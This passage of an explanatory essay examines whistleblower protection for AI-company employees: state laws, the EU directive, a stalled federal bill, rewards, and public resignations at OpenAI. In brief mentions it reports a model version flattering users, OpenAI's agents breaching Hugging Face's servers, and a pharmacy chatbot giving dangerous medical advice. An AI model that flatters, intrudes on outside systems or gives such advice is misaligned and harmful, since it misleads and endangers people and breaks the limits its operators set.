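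The law protects employees more strongly on the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters in disputes like the one over "adult mode", where the employer gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal.

New York protects whistleblowers through its general labour law rather than its AI law, the RAISE Act. An employee must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. The pharmacy chain's customer-service agent would have a reasonable case under this law, because advice that could cause serious bleeding is a specific danger to public health. SB 53 doesn't cover her employer.

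Illinois passed its own AI safety law in July 2026. The law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). An employee who wants her job back would therefore have to sue under the older Illinois Whistleblower Act.

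In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The AI Office, which oversees the most powerful general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, in any official EU language. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. If an employer then punishes someone who reported, it has to prove that it had another reason.

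European law protects whistleblowers only if they report a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous fault may itself be a breach. Employees who report dangers in high-risk systems have less protection for now, because the EU has postponed most of the duties on those systems and an employee can't report a breach of a duty that doesn't yet apply.

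The American laws in the table don't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. EU law protects them only in some cases, such as when official reports have led to no appropriate action within the time limit or when the public faces imminent danger. Yet many of the documents and accounts that revealed the cases in earlier sections, from Meta's scam ads to OpenAI's exit agreements, reached the public through journalists.

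### The federal bill in December 2026

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, gives AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

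According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day it was introduced and was still there in June 2026. By then, only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill. In October 2026, one of those groups, the National Whistleblower Center, was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

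In June, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also protect contractors. This would be useful because contractors often review chatbot conversations and test models, and a company can end their work without formally dismissing them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. The text combines the version the committee approved on June 16 with the one the House passed on July 22, so an amendment proposed by individual senators isn't automatically included. The committee's announcement doesn't mention whistleblowers. AI employees will have no federal whistleblower law of their own until Congress passes one and the president signs it.

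### Paying whistleblowers

The SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar reward for AI whistleblowers, with a higher percentage if fines are too small to make up for the lucrative careers they may lose. In their sample, money seemed to motivate only 27% of people, but just four of the 30 had used a process that could have paid them.

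A share of a small fine wouldn't persuade many AI researchers to report violations. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Even a 30% share of that would be $900,000, less than half of what Kokotajlo put at risk, and the whistleblower would get it only if the state won. European fines can be much larger. For an AI developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be 3% of that, or €600 million, and a 10% share would be €60 million. But the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't provide for rewards.

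Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine can't reward someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine. A government could instead pay fixed awards for useful safety information, but an official would then have to judge how useful the information was.

Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to the incentive to obey the law as long as they don't succeed. Checking them still takes time. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics of the programme say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which works out at two or three per employee every working day. A new AI office with the same workload could easily miss an important transcript.

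Rewards can also give employees a reason to delay reporting. If the fine, and so the reward, grows with the harm, someone who reports a fault after a year could earn more than someone who reports it in the first week. The SEC reduces awards for people who delay unreasonably, and an AI programme would need the same rule. Beri and Baker report that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral motives, but they still think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

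Rewards for whistleblowers seem worth trying for clear breaches of law. But a small chance of a large payment may not persuade an employee to come forward if she fears nobody will read her report, so the government should first make sure it has enough qualified staff to investigate.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since a competitor could copy a training method and a criminal could use a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards. But an employee can usually report a danger without revealing either. The pharmacy agent needs to show a regulator only one transcript, and a tester at OpenAI could have described version HH's flattery without explaining how the company had trained it.

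American law already lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection, too, doesn't cover an employee with evidence of a danger that breaks no law. Congress could extend it to substantial and specific dangers, while still allowing companies to sue employees who publish their secrets or sell them to competitors.

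Outside evaluators could offer an intermediate route, since they can examine confidential evidence without publishing it. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House agreement that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days later. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

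Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a position between the two. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that knowing what kind of information was involved was crucial to judging whether the dismissals were justified. A leaked training method would call for a very different response from a candid remark about weak monitoring. OpenAI could describe the information in general terms without publishing it.

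Honest whistleblowers can make mistakes. An employee who sees only part of a project may not know that another team has fixed the problem, and a public accusation can harm innocent colleagues before anyone checks it. The proposed federal law and the EU rules therefore protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong, but not people who deliberately lie. A regulator can check a report before anyone's name appears in a newspaper, which is a good reason to make reporting to regulators safer and easier than going to the press.

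### Whether disclosure stops the harm

Reporting to a regulator may be slow. Under the EU directive, an authority has three months to tell a whistleblower what it is doing about a report, or six in justified cases. If the fault is real, the pharmacy bot gives its dangerous answer to about 20 people a day, or 1,800 in three months. If a journalist published the transcript in three days, the number of people who get that answer might fall to 60.

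But the medical adviser puts the chance of a persistent fault at only 20%. If the agent goes to the press and the error was a one-off, the story could lead some readers to distrust correct warnings about their medicines. A good regulator would avoid both problems by asking the chain to immediately block questions about blood thinners, at a cost of $200 a day, while the regulator investigated.

Whistleblowing to a regulator works only if the regulator has the authority to halt a system or enough influence to persuade the company to do so. SB 53 allows fines but doesn't give California's Attorney General a general power to withdraw a dangerous model. The AI Office can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The same report could therefore lead to a fine in California but get the model withdrawn in the EU.

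A powerful regulator can also ignore a warning. Harry Markopolos, one of the whistleblowers in the 30-case study, began telling the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The business collapsed only in December 2008, when Madoff confessed. Beri and Baker found that continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the cases where the end date was known.

Publicity sometimes works much faster. In September 2021, less than two weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's research about teenage girls, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. The limits on how long teenagers can use Meta's apps came almost five years later, with the proposed settlement of August 2026. Frances Haugen's documents helped pause one product quickly, but they mostly led to investigations and lawsuits about what Meta had already done.

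Under pressure, a company may drop a plan or an embarrassing contract more readily than it would change a profitable product. OpenAI, for example, could abandon its exit agreements without losing customers.

The possibility of disclosure can also prevent harm before anyone speaks out. Suppose a fault would cost a company $15 million to repair and $100 million if exposed. If the company sees a 5% chance that an insider will reveal the fault, leaving it alone costs $5 million on average. If better whistleblower protection raises that chance to 20%, the average cost rises to $20 million, and repairing the fault is cheaper. The public would never hear that the protection had worked. The company could also respond by telling fewer employees about its problems, or by avoiding research that might reveal them, as former employees allege Meta did after Haugen's leak.

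Insiders matter most when no outsider can notice the problem. Koch notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers, but if the agents had broken rules only inside OpenAI's systems, the public would probably have needed an employee to tell them.

### Resigning in public

An employee can also resign and explain why. This is safer than whistleblowing in one way, because the company can no longer dismiss her. She can also criticise its priorities without revealing documents. But she loses access to new evidence and any influence over the next launch, and no authority has to investigate a resignation letter.

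Some of OpenAI's safety staff have made their concerns public. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Lawfare. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said it had struggled to get enough. His resignation drew attention to the broken promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after he left.

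David Robinson's job made his resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 especially significant. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks.

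In his essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He is criticizing a strategy, so there may be no particular breach for a regulator to investigate. His argument is strongest for failures that OpenAI can't reverse, because trial and error can be sensible when failures are small and the company can reverse them, as it did with version HH.

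Some readers were suspicious of his motives. 爱范儿 quotes commenters who want people who resign from AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful, though it might not show what the commenters expect. Someone who still owns OpenAI shares loses money if his criticism lowers their value, which makes the criticism more credible. He risks less if he has sold them, but he may have waited to speak until he could afford to be honest.

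Employees can give evidence after they leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement in early September and testified to the New York City Council a month later. He said AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A city council has little power over how these companies train their models, but testimony can prompt legislators elsewhere to ask for documents.

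A threat to resign can have more effect than a resignation, especially if many people make it together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. He returned within days. The employees were defending their chief executive rather than warning about a product, and their own shares were at stake. A safety researcher who resigns alone has far less leverage, and the company can replace her with someone less worried about the risk.
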